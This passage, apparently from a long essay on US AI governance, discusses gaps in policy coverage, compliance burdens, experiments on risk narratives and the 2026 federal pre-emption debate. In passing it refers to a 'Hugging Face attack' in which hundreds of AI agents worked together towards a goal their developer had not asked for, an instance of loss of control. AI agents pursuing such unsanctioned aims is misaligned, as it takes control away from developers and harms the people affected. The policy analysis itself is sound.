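| Interactions between many AI agents | 9 | 1% | 1 |

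Federal officials and legislators wrote about weapons and cyberattacks more often than about discrimination, probably because so many of the documents (415) touch on national security. They wrote far less about losing control of AI. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents worked together towards something their developer had not asked for, so the attack fits both of the last two rows of the table. Only one document had specific measures for the last row.

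Counting documents is crude, because a dead bill counts as much as a statute. The collection also leaves out general laws such as negligence and public nuisance, the first that anyone could use after the attack. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the documents. It was chosen after five models were compared with six human reviewers on only six documents, according to *Mapping the AI governance landscape*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns on its *Risk subdomain* page that the sorting tends to find coverage where there is only general language about governance. If so, even the low figures in the table may be too high.

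The same research programme sorted about 1,000 documents, most of them American, by the stage of an AI system's life they cover. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI lifecycle stages* reports that the documents mention risks most often at deployment and during operation, and calls this "a post-hoc framing". Risks specific to frontier AI tended to appear rarely or at only a few stages. This supports the objection that governance starts too late, although security flaws and privacy appear at all six stages, from planning onwards.

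### False reassurance and lost time

A company can do a lot of paperwork without becoming safer. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) classifies 125 of 831 proposed precautions, drawn from 13 documents, as "risk management". These range from reviewing a developer's safety framework to updating the checks a company makes before it buys AI software. The researchers warn that an organisation could do nearly any of these things and believe, or claim, that it was managing risk. The documents rarely mention aligning models with human goals, which the researchers consider fundamental to preventing a catastrophe.

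Hung and colleagues raise a similar worry about governments, which may acknowledge a risk without creating enforceable duties to address it. They add that a short or vague document does not prove this. The better evidence comes from outside AI. BP's managers at Texas City were reassured by a falling injury rate, and a board that receives clean bias audits every year could make the same mistake about its models.

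The argument that a partial law creates a false sense of security is too broad if it counts against every partial law. Newsom used it when he vetoed SB 1047, and California then had no frontier safety law for a year. A less drastic remedy is to require auditors to report what they did not test.

Compliance work can also take time from safety work. Lawrence Casalino and colleagues found in 2016 that American medical practices in four specialties spent about 785 hours per doctor each year reporting on the quality of their care. Doctors did about a sixth of this work, and their staff did the rest. Safety researchers call procedures that pile up without making anyone safer "safety clutter".

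How much compliance with rules on present harms takes away from a frontier developer's work on catastrophic risk depends on who does the compliance work. A statistician who checks a hiring tool for bias would not otherwise be isolating test machines. Security engineers, lawyers and senior managers are more likely to be needed for both. Suppose a developer has 50 people who can design a secure test environment, and a new reporting duty takes four hours of each person's 40-hour week. The developer loses the equivalent of five of them, and may not be able to hire replacements quickly because few people have the skill. Legislators could reduce the loss by accepting one report for several laws and by asking for records that the engineers need anyway.

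### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Another possible drawback is political. People who work on present harms have long complained that talk of human extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

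Hoes and Gilardi showed participants five news headlines on one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms such as bias, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the harm was and how much it would matter.

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people care less about immediate harms. In the second study, the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points out of 10, which was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests. The drop did not reappear in the third and largest study. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

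This is good evidence that individuals do not have a fixed stock of worry, but it does not show whether the same is true of institutions. A participant can rate both risks highly without a trade-off, but a legislature has limited committee time and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, makes this point and leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites researchers who argue that influential governance agendas have created a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

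The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias, privacy and copyright, a clear case of an institution choosing some AI risks over others. Its editors may have been right, since other bodies study those subjects, but governments that rely on the report will now read less about them.

### One agenda or several

The Center for AI Safety wanted both camps to campaign for the same rules. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gives a deeper reason to do so by arguing that harms from present AI systems can make other existential risks worse. For example, recommendation algorithms that spread false medical claims could weaken the response to a pandemic. On this view, some work on present harms already reduces catastrophic risk. The paper is presented as a first step and does not estimate how large the effect is.

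A 2023 editorial in *Nature* took the opposing view, telling readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a philosophical reply, asks why we should not care about both present harms and future risks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument. It suggests that ChatGPT, rather than talk of extinction, may explain the surge of investment in AI. But it accepts that technology executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and recommend self-regulation.

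Others think the shared agenda is too modest. Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks, and the experts' average estimate stayed above 10% for five risks even with mitigations. If those estimates are roughly right, a coalition that secures incident reports and audits has not achieved enough. The non-profits that sued in November to freeze frontier development evidently agree. They include a child-safety group, so people whose first concern is present harms do not always want milder rules.

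People focused on present AI harms and people focused on catastrophic risk can share tools such as audits and whistleblower protection without either group giving up much. They are more likely to come into conflict when a legislature offers to strengthen one group's preferred rules in exchange for weakening the other's.

### The fight over federal pre-emption

That offer has been under discussion in Washington for most of 2026. Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, which make up most of America's AI legislation. Technology companies want one national standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt at a ban, attached to a defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

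In December 2025, President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. He ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and cut states with "onerous" ones off from some federal broadband money. The parts on lawsuits and funding made no exception for laws on present harms or catastrophic risk, although the order also called for a federal bill that would leave some state laws alone, including those on child safety. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a milder law based on notices to the public, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. Colorado had already postponed the original law once, so the lawsuits may not be the main reason for the change.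 Still, this present-harm law was replaced while SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, stayed in force.

In March the White House asked Congress to let states keep using general laws to protect children and consumers and to prevent fraud, but said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Under the plan, states also should not penalise a developer for a crime that somebody else commits with its product. That limit would threaten state claims over shootings like Florida's. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) says the plan appears designed to win over sceptics by addressing popular concerns such as chatbots' effects on children. Protections against present harms would in effect help win support for ending state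 rules on frontier models.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a better bargain. Their draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, but not how people use it. In return, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). SB 53 does not require audits, and its penalties do not accumulate daily.

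The draft would have let states keep rules that apply once a model is released, but not rules that apply during development. Some rules aimed at present harms would therefore have been lost, and Trahan's office named California's requirement to publish summaries of training data as one of them. The federal duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours, so opposition to pre-emption has united the two camps more reliably than any joint proposal.

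A narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would keep general law, rules for companies that use AI, and protections for minors. California's suit against OpenAI rests on general law, so it would probably survive unless courts read the ban broadly. Efforts to fix SB 53 would be more at risk, because the ban would cover the wider incident reports and independent tests that Newsom's advisers recommended in November. SB 53's faulty definition of an incident could also stay in place for the three years of the ban.

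The November elections changed the bill's prospects, because Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also extend incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

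At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, proposed that states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and that the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This division makes sense only if Congress acts on those risks. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia was not confident of a comprehensive federal law within a year, and that Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, did not expect one.

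Trahan's approach would avoid that gap, but somebody would have to decide which law is stronger. Suppose the federal law gave developers 15 days to report any loss of control, and a state law gave them 48 hours but covered only events that hurt someone. The state's deadline is stricter, but only the federal law would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.
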